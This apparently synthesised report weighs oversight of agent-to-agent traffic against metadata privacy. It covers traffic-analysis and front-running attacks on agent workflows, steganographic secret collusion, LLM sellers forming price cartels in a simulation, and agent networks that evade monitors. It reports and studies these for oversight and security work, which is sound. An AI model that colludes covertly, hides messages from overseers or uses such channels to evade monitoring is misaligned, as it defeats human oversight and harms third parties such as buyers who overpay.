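# Can monitoring agent traffic coexist with metadata privacy between agents?

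## What agents send each other and who can see it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with some autonomy by taking actions and exchanging messages. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Agents that belong to different people and firms now contact one another directly. Their owners want to keep outsiders from reading this traffic, and some would like to hide even the fact that two agents are in contact. But overseers want to see enough of it to detect misuse by agents. In this report, an overseer is anyone charged with detecting such misuse, whether a developer, a deployer, a platform, a regulator or the police. Overseers look for collusion, among other things, which is coordination between agents against the interests of their principals or of third parties.

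Two open standards shape most of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data, while Agent2Agent (A2A) connects independent agents to each other, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Before A2A, firms needed custom code for each pairing if their agents had to hand work to another firm's agents, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Google launched A2A in April 2025, the first stable version followed in March 2026, and in August 2026 the project moved to the foundation that already hosted MCP. More than 150 organisations back A2A. Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to the agents inside apps, and Google Cloud and PayPal are building a payment layer to run alongside it.

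### One task, from lookup to completion

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for programmers, gives the example of a planning agent that needs a driving route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls. The planning agent gives the job to a vendor's agent it has never dealt with before.

The planner first has to find the vendor. Every A2A agent has an Agent Card, a machine-readable file with its name, skills, address and accepted forms of authentication. If the planner knows the vendor's web domain, it fetches the card from a fixed path there. It can also query a registry, a searchable catalogue of cards, for agents with a particular skill, such as image generation (A2A Project, *Agent Discovery in A2A*). Or the planner's owner may have entered the vendor's details by hand. A2A defines no standard registry, so a firm with many agents has to build or buy one, as the second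 part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) explains.

The planner then sends its request. The vendor's server can answer a trivial request immediately. Otherwise it opens a task, a unit of work with its own identifier and a state, which moves from "submitted" to "working". The planner can follow the work by checking at intervals, by holding open a connection that streams updates, or by providing a web address (a webhook) where the vendor's server posts them. The vendor's agent may pause to request more information or a credential, and if the planner is itself working for another agent, it can pass the request to that agent. At the end, the vendor's server returns an artifact, here the route, and marks the task as completed.

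The planner can't see how the vendor's agent found the route. A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. The client gets a card, a task identifier and a series of states, but no access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The vendor's agent might well call a mapping service, perhaps over MCP, in which a host application runs clients that send requests to servers (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). The planner's owner would not see those calls. Even this small job therefore consists of several conversations, and no single party necessarily holds the records of all of them.

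### Content, metadata and encryption

The words of the request (Mountain View, airport, no tolls) are content. Metadata is everything else about the message: sender, receiver, time, size and direction. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, a study of what agent traffic exposes, writes the part of a message $m$ that an outsider can observe as

$$\text{obs}(m) = (src, dst, t, \ell, d),$$

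where $src$ and $dst$ are the identifiers of the two endpoints, $t$ is the time, $\ell$ the length and $d$ the direction. Over time these observations add up to a communication graph, the record of which agents contact which, when and how often. Metadata privacy is the property that an observer cannot reconstruct that graph.

How well encryption protects a message's content depends on where the message is decrypted. A2A runs over ordinary web encryption (TLS), which protects messages one hop at a time. Agent messages often pass through relay servers, message brokers and other intermediaries. Microsoft's tutorial *E2E Encrypted Agent Messaging* warns that TLS ends at each of these, so whoever runs one can read the text. End-to-end encryption prevents this because only the two communicating agents hold the keys.

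The main agent protocols do not yet provide message-level confidentiality by default. A draft before the IETF, the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards, lists this as one of three gaps in existing agent-to-agent protocols. AGNTCY (2026), an open-source project, offers an add-on transport for A2A called SLIM, which encrypts messages end to end so that relays cannot read what they forward. But SLIM still delivers each message to a persistent name, as Dangol points out, so the relay can still see which agent is writing to which. Stronger encryption of the content would not change this, because some part of the network needs the destination to deliver the message.

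What an outsider can see therefore depends on where they observe the traffic. The table uses Dangol's four vantage points and assumes every payload is end-to-end encrypted.

| Vantage point | Who might be there | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Internet provider, cloud host | Both endpoints' identifiers, and the time, size and direction of each message on the links it covers |
| Relay | Gateway, broker, messaging service | Sender, receiver, time and volume of whatever it forwards |
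| Registry | Operator of an agent catalogue | Who looked up which agent or skill, and the first steps of connecting |
| Endpoint | Either agent's owner, or anyone with its logs | Its own exchanges in full, content included; more if several endpoints pool their records |

In the route example, if the planner used a registry, the registry's operator sees that it looked up a routing agent. Someone watching the network sees when the connection opens, the size of the request, and the timing of the updates. If the planner asked for updates by webhook, its callback address is visible too. Without reading any of the content, these observers together know that this planner used this vendor, when, and roughly how much data moved. Because cards advertise skills, the vendor's identity can suggest the kind of job, and Dangol's tests recovered the type of task from metadata well above chance.

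Protocol designers also partly decide what counts as metadata. The July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires every request over the web to carry the tool's name in a header, so that a gateway can route and authorise the request without parsing its body. TLS hides that header from the network but not from a gateway where the TLS connection ends, and a tool name such as "payments" reveals a good deal by itself.

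No outsider sees the whole graph, though a few companies see a lot of it. Dangol crawled the public MCP registry and found 1,424 distinct endpoints that a remote client could reach. Cloudflare stood in front of 42% of them, and Cloudflare, Amazon and Google together accounted for 75%. Dangol treats these figures as indicative because the registry changes fast and is partly experimental. They count servers, not messages, and each provider sees only the connections into the servers it fronts. A provider that ends the TLS connection for a server can also read the content, unless the agents have added their own end-to-end encryption.

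### Where the overseers stand

The deployer, meaning the person or firm that runs an agent, is at an endpoint and sees more than any other overseer: the messages in plain text, the tool calls and the logs. But one request can cross from A2A into an agent that calls several MCP servers through a gateway, and Ghumare reports that each layer keeps separate records, although task identifiers help to join them. The deployer sees nothing beyond the other party's server.

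If an agent calls a model on the developer's servers, the developer sees the text that goes into and comes out of the model. If the deployer downloads the model and runs it in-house, the developer sees nothing. A relay, which is a platform that carries messages between agents, sees at least who writes to whom. Regulators can't observe the traffic directly, so they depend on what one of the other parties has recorded and can be made to hand over. The police are in much the same position, except where they can tap the network.

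How much this matters depends heavily on who owns the agents. A firm that deploys all of them controls both ends of every conversation, and probably the gateway between them, so it can log what it likes. It can hide the whole communication graph from outsiders and still oversee the agents just as well. Dangol makes a similar comparison with traffic between a company's internal software services, where only the operator is in a position to read the graph, and it already sees everything inside.

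When traffic passes between independent owners, however, each owner sees only its own end, and nobody has the job of looking at the whole. The large hosting companies have the widest view, but selling hosting does not in itself make them overseers. The parties with complete records of a conversation may also be the wrong ones to rely on. If the agents of two competing sellers agree on a common price, both sellers have the whole exchange in their logs, but neither has much reason to show it to anyone. To catch that case, an overseer needs either some view of the traffic from outside or a way to make the endpoints produce evidence.

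### Who has asked for private channels

The best-known requests for private agent channels appeared on Moltbook, a forum where agents post and humans may only watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that an agent complained in one thread that "the humans are screenshotting us", and that others proposed an "agent-only language for private communication". Other posts, which seemed to show agents asking for encrypted spaces beyond human view, drew alarmed headlines.

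Much of this was doubtful. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a researcher traced the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led back to human accounts that were marketing AI messaging apps, and the post in the third did not exist. Kahn also offers an explanation for any genuine posts, which is that language models learn from science fiction and Reddit threads, where requests to talk in private are likely to appear. In *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026), Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz says there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post. Wiz counted about 17,000 human owners behind the more than 1.6 million registered agents, and Nagli had got his own agent to register a million. However, Platformer notes that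 when the writer Scott Alexander connected an agent to the site, it produced posts much like the rest, which suggests that bots did write a good part of them. The posts are poor evidence that agents want privacy, and somewhat better evidence that people see a product in private messaging for agents.

The owners of agents on Moltbook also had a more ordinary reason to want their agents' messages protected. Wiz found an exposed database of private messages between agents, some of which contained OpenAI API keys in plain text. End-to-end encryption would have kept those messages unreadable, but anyone with the database could still have seen which agents had written to each other.

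At least two companies now sell products in this area, though sales figures would be stronger evidence of demand. AgentDM offers direct messages between agents, with an alias for each agent and a $5 monthly plan that allows messaging across accounts. In *Agent to Agent Communication*, company text reproduced in a directory of MCP servers, AgentDM promises that it does not monitor, filter, scan or moderate content and stores none beyond delivery. That promise depends on the company's conduct, because all messages go through its server, which also translates between A2A and MCP and can copy conversations into a customer's Slack channels. Both jobs require text that the server can read, and the description does not claim end-to-end encryption. The server must also handle the sender and recipient of every message, and it offers read receipts. Yet AgentDM also promotes the ability to watch agents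 coordinate in Slack, which it says gives customers "full transparency into their work".

Nym tries to hide metadata with a mixnet, a chain of servers that delays and reorders encrypted messages so that an observer cannot match senders to receivers. It now markets the service to agents as customers. On 5 May 2026, its team ran a test in which an agent bought access and connected without human help. Nym calls this "early-stage R&D" and had verified the full process only on Apple computers. The test confirmed that the agent's traffic emerged from a Nym address instead of its own, and Nym says the stored credentials cannot be linked to the wallet that paid for them. Neither result measures whether an observer could still recognise the agent from the timing of its traffic. Full mixnet mode ran at 0.08 megabytes a second, against 4.71 with no protection, and Nym recommends a faster two-server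 tunnel for most agent work. That tunnel lacks the mixnet's deliberate delays, which make timing analysis harder.

AgentDM promises its customers not to look at the content it relays, and Nym gives its customers some protection from observers on the network. Neither service hides anything from the person who runs the agent and controls its machine. The fear on Moltbook, by contrast, was of agents hiding their messages from their own principals.

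### Which overseer, seeing what, and privacy from whom

Whether monitoring can coexist with metadata privacy depends on who is monitoring and from whom the metadata is hidden. A firm can read its own agents' logs while a mixnet hides their traffic from internet providers. These goals don't conflict, because the firm deploys the agents and sees everything they send and receive, while the privacy is from the network. But if a regulator wants the communication graph of agents with a thousand different owners, and those owners want to hide it from every third party, the goals do conflict, because the regulator is a third party.

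Most of the disagreement lies between these two cases, and much of it is about what the overseer needs to see. The overseer might need the full content of messages, the graph of who messages whom without the content, a single message that its recipient chose to report, or only a proof that an agent followed some rule. It also matters whether one party can see this without everyone else at the same vantage point seeing it too. To assess any design, we therefore need to know which overseer it serves, what that overseer sees, and from whom the traffic stays private, especially when the agents have many owners and no common overseer.

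## The case for hiding which agents talk to each other

Supporters of metadata privacy argue that a list of contacts can reveal much of what people encrypt their messages to hide. Researchers tested this on humans long before AI agents began exchanging messages, and some of their clearest results come from telephone records.

### What telephone records gave away

American law lets government agencies get a phone call's metadata more easily than its content, partly on the assumption that nobody could infer specific sensitive details from metadata. In 2016 Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell published a test of that assumption. According to Stanford University's *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information*, they built a smartphone app that collected the numbers, times and lengths of past calls and texts. More than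 800 volunteers supplied records of over 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts.

The researchers then worked out whom some of the volunteers had contacted. One had phoned a cardiologist, a local drugstore and a hotline for a cardiac arrhythmia monitor, and so probably had the condition. Another had often called a gun dealer that advertises AR semi-automatic rifles, as well as the support line of a firm that makes them. Under the surveillance rules of the time, the National Security Agency could examine a suspect's contacts and then the contacts of those contacts. The team estimated that this would cover roughly 25,000 people starting from a single phone.

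*MetaPhone* (Mutchler, 2014), a report on an earlier stage of the project, found that of 546 participants, 57% had called a health service at least once, 40% a financial service and 8% a religious organisation. The team guessed that people belonged to the religion they phoned most, and this matched the Facebook profiles of 11 of the 15 people it could check. The report also describes five participants whose calls formed a revealing pattern. Public sources confirmed that one had a heart condition and another owned a rifle, and the researchers thought the other three cases too sensitive to ask about.

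Mayer and colleagues called their dataset "small and unrepresentative" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2016). Two confirmed cases show that such inferences can be right, but fifteen people are too few to estimate reliably how often. But the team used fairly crude methods and only about six months of records, while phone companies hold years of them.

### What is different about agents

The Stanford team first had to find out who was behind each phone number. In the 2014 data, a search of Yelp and Google Places identified only 18% of the 33,688 numbers that participants had contacted. Agent protocols remove much of this work, because agents, registry entries and MCP tools usually carry labels that describe what they do. If a client contacts a contract-review agent, an observer who knows the label also learns the kind of task. According to Dangol, agent traffic differs from ordinary messaging in three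 ways: its meaningful labels, its predictable order and its direct link to action. These features help a registry operator most, since an observer on the network may have to infer them from lookups and recurring patterns.

Agent workflows also tend to run in a predictable order, with discovery before delegation and delegation before tool calls, so an observer who recognises the first steps can guess the next ones. In Dangol's example, a client looks up a sanctions-screening agent and then contacts agents for payment settlement and contract review. An observer can infer, well before the deal closes, that the client is probably assembling a cross-border transaction. The Stanford researchers, by contrast, analysed records of phone calls that people had already made.

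Agents often act without a person reviewing each step, so an observer who foresees an agent's next action may be able to act first. This already happens on decentralised cryptocurrency exchanges, where traders watch pending transactions and place their own ahead of them, a practice called front-running. Dangol therefore treats the exposure as a threat both to privacy and to the integrity of the workflow, meaning its ability to run as its principal intends.

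The observer may also be an outsider. Traffic between agents of different firms crosses networks and relays owned by third parties, some of whom may have a stake in the outcome.

A few hosting companies are especially well placed to observe agent traffic. In a sample of 179 remote MCP endpoints from two public registries, *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that Cloudflare hosted 85.5% of those that responded. The ordinary web is also concentrated, though less so. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) matched about 1.4 million address records of web domains to their owners and found that Cloudflare had 40.0% and the top three providers had 59.2%. The comparison is rough because one study counted servers and the other counted address records. Neither study shows that these companies monitor agent traffic.

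### What an observer can recover

To find out how much the metadata reveals, Dangol recorded traffic between real agents, the official A2A samples, which ran unmodified and used OpenAI and Google Gemini models. An orchestrator, a program that assigns the steps of a job, combined them into nine classes of workflow, each with three different compositions of agents. Dangol kept each message's metadata and discarded its body. The dataset card, *a2a metatrace* (2026), lists 270 workflows and 101,516 messages.

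The first workflow in the dataset appears to be a request for a currency quote. The client sends a 92-byte query to the registry and gets 425 bytes back. It then sends 355 bytes to an agent, waits about 1.4 seconds, and receives a long run of updates of roughly 140 bytes each. A person would struggle to interpret this pattern, but a classifier can train on labelled examples of all nine classes and learn the typical message sizes, pauses and sequence of each.

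Dangol's classifier identified the right class 67% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. It used only what is visible from the network, without any of the registry's labels. Its accuracy was 37% with the first three-tenths of each workflow and reached 67% with the first four-tenths. The result did not depend on the long runs of small updates. When Dangol merged each run into a single observation, the average workflow shrank from 376 messages to 11, but accuracy barely changed.

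This classifier was deliberately untuned, so a determined observer might do better on the same data. But it had a large advantage because its training data included every composition. When Dangol held one composition out of the training data and tested on it, accuracy fell to 0.18, and the classifier never recognised seven of the nine classes. It could also identify the exact composition, out of 27, about as well as the class. It had learned to recognise particular workflows and could not identify the purpose of a new one.

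When a firm's agents run the same purchasing routine every morning, an observer has many chances to learn the traffic pattern. A one-off negotiation is much safer. The observer also needs labelled examples, which are easy enough to get for public agents. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, made their own by sending the agents suitable prompts and recording the traffic. This would be harder for a private combination of agents inside another firm.

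Agent traffic is not unusually easy to read, either. Dangol ran the same method on call records from Alibaba's microservices, the small internal programs that make up a large application. The classifier scored 0.92 at recovering the type of service, against 0.66 for agents on the same features. With only the first tenth of the sequence, the scores were 0.87 and 0.37. This result counts against any argument for hiding agent traffic because it is exceptionally revealing. Dangol instead bases the argument on who is watching and what they can do with what they infer.

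All of this comes from one independent researcher, who also designed the compositions and labels. The nearest outside check is *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), which recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten categories of task, including coding, bargaining and contract analysis. An observer that could see the times, sizes and directions of encrypted packets, but no addresses, identified the category with about 85% accuracy, against 10% by chance. When the observer saw the traffic of just one agent in the team, accuracy was still 66.5% if the agents all talked directly to each other and 78% if a central planner coordinated them.

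Pouryousef and colleagues' experiment differs from Dangol's because they observed traffic between agents and their language models, not the messages between agents. They tested their classifier on tasks it had not trained on, but always from the same ten categories. When they trained it on one way of organising the team and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. Like the results on held-out compositions, this suggests that much of what these classifiers learn is how a familiar team divides up its work.

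Pouryousef and colleagues also assumed that the observer knows where each job starts and ends, and that every job belongs to one of the ten categories. I'd expect lower figures on a busy link, where many jobs overlap and many are unfamiliar. Still, encrypted traffic has now revealed task types at rates well above chance in two separate groups of traces.

### What a correct guess is worth

Knowing the type of a workflow harms nobody until someone acts on it. Dangol therefore measures how much the metadata helps an adversary that can interfere with a limited number of workflows and has to choose which ones. The measure, called the capture ratio, compares this adversary with one that picks at random and with an oracle that always picks correctly:

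$$\kappa = \frac{J_{\text{inf}} - J_{\text{blind}}}{J_{\text{orc}} - J_{\text{blind}}},$$

where each $J$ is the number of targets that the informed adversary, the blind one or the oracle hits. A ratio of 0 means that the metadata was no help, and 1 means that it was as good as knowing the answer.

The formula becomes simpler if the adversary's budget $B$ equals the number of targets. Let $p$ be the prevalence, the share of all workflows that are targets, and let $P$ be the precision, the share of the adversary's picks that turn out to be targets. The informed adversary then hits $BP$ targets, the blind one $Bp$ on average, and the oracle all $B$. The budget cancels, which leaves

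$$\kappa = \frac{P - p}{1 - p}.$$

With nine equal classes in 270 workflows, each class has 30 members, so $p = 30/270 \approx 0.111$. An adversary that picks 30 workflows at random correctly identifies 3.3 targets on average. Dangol measured a capture ratio of 0.63 on the full workflows, averaged over the choice of target class. Solving for precision gives $P = 0.63 \times 0.889 + 0.111 \approx 0.67$, or about 20 correct picks out of 30. If the adversary sees only the first fifth of each workflow before choosing, the ratio is 0.41, or about 14 correct picks.

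The capture ratio counts only the adversary's top picks, so the adversary's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to the danger. In a test over a live A2A connection, Dangol padded the messages and changed the agents' identifiers. The classifier still identified the workflow's class 37.5% of the time, more than twice the chance rate of 16.7%, but the capture ratio was only 0.02. The remaining signal was strong enough to sort workflows roughly but too weak to pick out the ones worth attacking.

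So far every workflow in the target class has counted as equally valuable, which favors the adversary. An observer who can tell a purchase from a translation job may not know whether the purchase is worth $50 or $5 million. Dangol ran a simulation that varied how closely a workflow's value depended on its type. The capture ratio was 0.86 when type fully determined value and 0.01 when the two were unrelated. The threat is therefore greatest in markets where certain kinds of job are reliably worth getting ahead of. If several adversaries see the same signal, each one's gain shrinks roughly in proportion to their number, but the total damage to the victims doesn't shrink.

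Dangol then actually ran the race. In each run of the workflow, a victim's agent first exchanged messages with a worker agent, then sent a request to a second agent, which gave a scarce slot to whoever asked first. The adversary watched the sizes and timing of the messages in the first step, guessed what was coming and tried to get its own request in before the victim's. In one version it had to guess which workflows were valuable, in another which capability the victim would use, and in the third which item the victim would bid on.

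With ordinary web encryption, the adversary captured nearly every high-value workflow in all three versions, across 100 rounds of each. When Dangol padded the first step's messages to a constant size, the adversary could still race but could no longer tell which workflows were high-value. Its capture rates fell to 0.53, 0.26 and 0.18, almost exactly what blind guessing would give (0.50, 0.25 and 0.17).

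These perfect scores are weak evidence of how often such an attack would succeed in practice, because Dangol built the testbed, including the scarce slot, and set up the worker agent so that its traffic depended on the type of workflow. The test does show that, with real A2A software, an observer can make the prediction and act on it quickly enough to win. Nobody has yet demonstrated the attack against deployed agents.

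### Five properties and the observers they defeat

Dangol sets out five properties that a connection between agents would need in order to withstand observers at the four vantage points (network, relay, registry and endpoint).

| Property | What it requires | Observer it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Unlinkability | Nobody can tell whether two interactions involve the same agent, because each uses a fresh identifier | Network observers and relays; it also hides an agent's lasting identity at the other vantage points |
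| No central observer | No single vantage point covers more than a small fraction of contacts, so rebuilding the graph takes several independent parties working together | A network observer with wide coverage, or a relay that many agents share |
| Deniability | An interaction leaves no record that would prove cryptographically to a third party that a given agent took part | An endpoint that keeps logs or pools them with others |
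| Metadata minimisation | Padding, batching or mixing makes the sizes and times of messages look alike | Network observers and relays that analyse traffic patterns |
| Discovery privacy | Looking up an agent does not reveal the skill sought, the agent chosen or the contact that follows | The registry, and any intermediary that helps to set up the connection |

Deniability is the awkward one for oversight, since it removes proof that one endpoint could otherwise hand to an investigator.

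Dangol defines full protection against a network observer by means of a guessing game. The adversary names two workflows, a coin toss decides which of them runs, and the adversary sees the resulting metadata and guesses. If $b$ is the outcome of the toss and $b'$ the guess, the adversary's advantage is

$$\text{Adv} = |2\Pr[b' = b] - 1|.$$

An adversary's advantage is 0 if it guesses at random and 1 if it is always right. The connection hides workflows completely if the advantage is 0 for every adversary and every pair of workflows.

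Under this definition, partial protection can fail because an adversary needs only one difference between the two workflows. Fresh identifiers make the names uninformative, and metadata minimisation does the same for sizes and times, but the number of messages and their directions can still differ. To remove that difference too, agents have to send cover traffic, which consists of dummy messages that keep the flow constant whatever the workflow is doing.

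The measurements support this. On the live A2A connection, with six classes, Dangol gave the classifier one kind of information at a time. The classifier identified the classes perfectly from endpoint identifiers alone. It scored 0.84 from timing, 0.68 from message sizes, and 0.45 from the sequence and number of messages, compared with 0.167 by chance. Removing any one kind of information lowered the score by at most 0.06, because each kind largely repeats the others.

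In the 270 recorded workflows, fresh identifiers alone made no difference, because one orchestrator stood in front of all the agents, so their identifiers carried little information. Padding and pacing the messages cut recovery from 6 times chance to 4.2 times, and adding fresh identifiers brought it down to chance. The live connection exposed finer detail, and the classifier stayed above chance there until Dangol also modelled constant cover traffic, which used 16 times the original bandwidth. None of these measures addressed the registry, which needs discovery privacy.

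Oblivious HTTP, an existing IETF standard, may therefore protect less than its name suggests. It splits a request between two parties, so that one knows who is asking and the other knows what they want. When Dangol tested it, it hid the discovery step, but the classifier could still recover the class at 0.65 because Oblivious HTTP doesn't change the timing or size of messages.

Another problem is that partial adoption protects workflows much less than full adoption. In a simulation, there was no improvement when a quarter of the agents offered protection, because a partly protected workflow has a recognisable pattern of its own. Recovery was still 0.91 when half of them did and 0.79 when three-quarters did, and it reached the protected level of 0.375 only when all of them did. Dangol nonetheless proposes that agents opt in one at a time through their Agent Cards. Early adopters would gain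 little unless the other agents in their workflows joined too, so I think the results better support building protection into the standard as a default.

Hiding which agents talk to each other would require some changes to A2A. Its login methods tie a client to a lasting identity, which unlinkability is supposed to prevent. Dangol would use tokens that prove what an agent is entitled to do without revealing which agent it is, and would let agents carry proof of their reputation in a similar way.

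### Whose privacy is at stake

One objection is that agents have no privacy to protect. "Agents are not data subjects," CPO Magazine writes. On this view, an agent has no dignity or reasonable expectation of privacy, and its prompts, tool calls and outputs are a piece of software's operational records. A company that gives an agent access to sensitive systems should certainly watch what it does there.

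Even so, one might want to hide the communication graph because it also contains information about the agents' principals. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose use of a diagnostic agent shows up in encrypted traffic. They trained a classifier to distinguish 50 agents by their traffic with users, and it scored 0.866 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and completeness. They then guessed people's occupations from their patterns of agent use.

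For simulated users in occupations where language models are widely useful, the correct group was among the top three guesses, out of twelve, 73.9% of the time. This fell to 58.9% across all 923 occupations in the database. For 49 real participants, whose preferences among agents stood in for observed traffic, it was 69.1%. Three random guesses would include the correct group 25% of the time if the groups were equally common, so the method is much better than chance but far from certain. It exposes information about the user, so the privacy concern does not depend on the agent's moral status.

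People who treat their agents as having private lives make the same distinction. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, describes users who limited their own oversight out of respect for the agent. One set up an email channel partly so that she wouldn't have to read her agent's letters. Another rarely interfered with her agent's diaries, but stepped in to protect her own information as soon as the agent revealed her occupation on a public forum.

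Firms usually have commercial reasons for hiding which agents talk to each other. A buyer whose agents are preparing a bid has good reason to keep the bid from competitors, just as it would if employees were preparing it. The objection in CPO Magazine concerns a company watching its own agents, which it can still do through its own logs when their contacts are hidden from outsiders.

The argument is more contentious when the observer is an overseer outside the firm. Dangol assumes from the start that no single party can be trusted with the whole communication graph. The capture ratio partly supports that caution, because the record is just as useful for front-running whoever holds it. Even if a regulator had no wish to exploit it, a dishonest employee or a thief with a copy would get the same 20 hits out of 30. But principals can also have bad reasons for secrecy. Two sellers whose agents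 are fixing a price want to keep their contacts private too, and all five properties would protect them as well as they protect honest principals.

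## The case for letting overseers see agent traffic

People who want overseers to see agent traffic start with cases of collusion. If two sellers' agents agree on a price, the buyers who overpay have no record of the conversation. These people accept that most of the traffic is harmless. But collusion happens between agents, so an overseer who examines them one at a time will probably miss it, and an overseer who can't tell which agents are in contact won't know where to look.

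### Collusion that agents hide

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) gave the first formal account of the problem. It defines collusion as coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended, and secret collusion as collusion through hidden channels that look innocuous. The agents hide their messages with steganography, which conceals that a message exists, whereas encryption conceals only its content. In one example, an agent passes inside investment information to a user in text that looks harmless to the system screening its output.

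The definition works well for a firm's own team of agents, which has one designer. But the agents of two competing sellers have no common designer, and both sellers may want to fix prices. For traffic between different owners, the definition therefore also has to cover harm to third parties.

Motwani and colleagues argue that agents can end up colluding in secret without any intention to deceive, simply because their objectives reward it. They split agent $i$'s objective into two parts, $J^i = g^i + h^i$. Here $g^i$ is the main goal, such as raising the value of a portfolio, and $h^i$ covers conditions on how the agent gets there, such as not committing fraud. The agents can behave normally ($f$), collude openly ($f_c$) or collude in secret ($f_{sc}$). The argument needs two assumptions:

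$$g^i(f_{sc}) = g^i(f_c) > g^i(f), \qquad h^i(f_{sc}) = h^i(f) > h^i(f_c).$$

Collusion helps agents achieve the main goal, and they incur a penalty only if someone catches them. Suppose normal behaviour scores 10, collusion raises that to 13, and the penalty is 5. Open collusion then scores 8 and secret collusion 13, so secret collusion is the best choice. The paper also ranks normal behaviour above open collusion, which requires the further assumption that the penalty exceeds the gain from collusion. With a penalty of only 2, open collusion would score 11 and beat normal behaviour.

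The assumption that $h^i(f_{sc}) = h^i(f)$ means that secret colluders are never caught. If an overseer catches them with probability $q$, their expected score in this example is $13 - 5q$, which drops below 10 once $q$ exceeds 0.6. With a penalty of 30 instead of 5, a 10% chance of discovery would be enough to remove the incentive to collude. Overseers can therefore deter collusion while seeing only part of the traffic, provided that the penalty is large.

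The paper assumes a monitor that can listen to every channel, and it lets agents encrypt their messages only if the monitor can decrypt them. Agents that want to collude secretly therefore need steganography. In the 2024 tests, models had limited steganographic skills, although these grew with general capability. On a channel that no overseer can read, agents would not need those skills because they could collude in plain language, and $q$ would be close to zero.

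Models have also colluded in plain language when they could message each other. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a simulated market in which each agent's only goal was to maximise its profit over the trading session, and agents could use an optional chat channel. Without being told to collude, models from every major developer repeatedly used the channel to form cartels and set price floors. One agent proposed that all sellers ask 63 in the next round and that nobody undercut.

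This was a simulation, and its prompts described each agent as a pure execution algorithm, which made collusion more likely than if the agents had been told to obey competition law. But anyone who read the chat would have spotted the cartel at once. The test is a strong practical argument for visibility, because overseers can catch some collusion today just by reading messages, and they would lose that ability if both the messages and the agents' contacts were hidden from them.

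### Agents that are safe only when apart

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, so developers can't avoid the problem just by testing each agent thoroughly before release. They call security in systems of agents "non-compositional" for this reason.

Suppose a clinic's scheduling agent can read patient records but can't email outsiders, and its marketing agent has the opposite permissions. Neither can leak a record alone, so testing each one separately would reveal no problem. But once they can exchange messages, the scheduling agent can send a record to the marketing agent, which can email it to an outsider, and each step may look like routine work.

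Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trace such failures to several causes. Agents hold different private information, as in the clinic. A network can amplify a small disturbance, so a malicious instruction can spread from one agent to many. Agents may also act through shared state, such as a common database or message board, which helps them coordinate but also gives attackers another way in. The system as a whole may pursue goals that no individual agent has.

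All of this supports watching the interactions as well as the agents, but it doesn't guarantee that watching will work. The same paper warns that even an overseer who sees every message may be unable to tell coordination from harmless traffic. It also describes its approach as anticipatory, meaning that it studies threats that systems of agents make possible but that few people have yet observed in practice.

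### Networks with nobody in charge

*Controversy surrounding Moltbook obscures its very real, novel, unexpressed and rapidly emerging safety risks*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, applied this worry to ordinary consumers' agents. A later, expanded version of the post discusses "private agent networks", in which many agents communicate through channels that no single monitor sees, keep what they learn between sessions, copy useful behaviour from one another and act in the world through tools and payments. It argues that every part such a network needs already exists somewhere and that these parts are improving quickly.

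The argument starts from the size of the agent population. According to the March post, Moltbook had nearly three million agents, of which people had verified just over 200,000. Even the smaller figure is a poor guide to how many are active. According to Platformer, the site claimed 1.5 million agents in its first days, but they had written only about 124,000 posts, so at most about one in twelve had posted. But Moltbook is only one site, and the author treats it as a visible sample of a much larger population that nobody has measured.

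These agents also need channels that no single monitor sees. The March post cites ClaudeConnect, a tool for private conversations between agents, and notes that each agent seems to decide what to tell its owner. The longer version adds AgentDM, which is a weaker example than it first appears. Only the company's promise keeps its traffic unwatched, and the company could withdraw that promise or a court could override it. A mixnet would be a better example.

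Persistence would turn a series of chats into a lasting network. Many agents run while their owners sleep, and they keep notes, files and sometimes a cryptocurrency wallet from one session to the next. The author examined the wallet of one agent built to cover its own costs. It had received 45 payments from 15 customers, earning about $0.035 in total, and had spent about $156 on computing. An agent can evidently earn money from strangers, but this one relied on a human backer for nearly all its costs.

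The most important premise for oversight is that nobody is responsible for the whole network. If thousands of people own one agent each, an owner who switches one off leaves all the others running. No owner can limit what the network does or shut it down, and most have no reason to try.

Agents that seem to have many separate owners can also be under one operator's control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that one operator can cheaply create or take over a fleet of agents and deny owning them, at which point "attribution collapses". Somebody is then responsible, but overseers can't tell who. A record of which agents act together would help them find out, whereas fresh identifiers for every interaction would make the search harder. Visibility is more directly useful here than in a truly leaderless network, where an overseer who finds collusion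 may still have nobody to hold to account.

### Are the parts close to becoming a whole?

The author does not claim that a private agent network exists today, or that current agents are colluding through undetectable steganography. In the longer version, the author also concedes that the parts come from developers who aren't coordinating, and that nobody has shown the parts can easily be joined into one working network. This gap is the main weakness of the argument.

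The March post tried to close the gap with numbers. With so many agents, it argued, whether private collusion is happening becomes "essentially probabilistic". If each of $n$ agents independently has a probability $p$ of trying to collude in private, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

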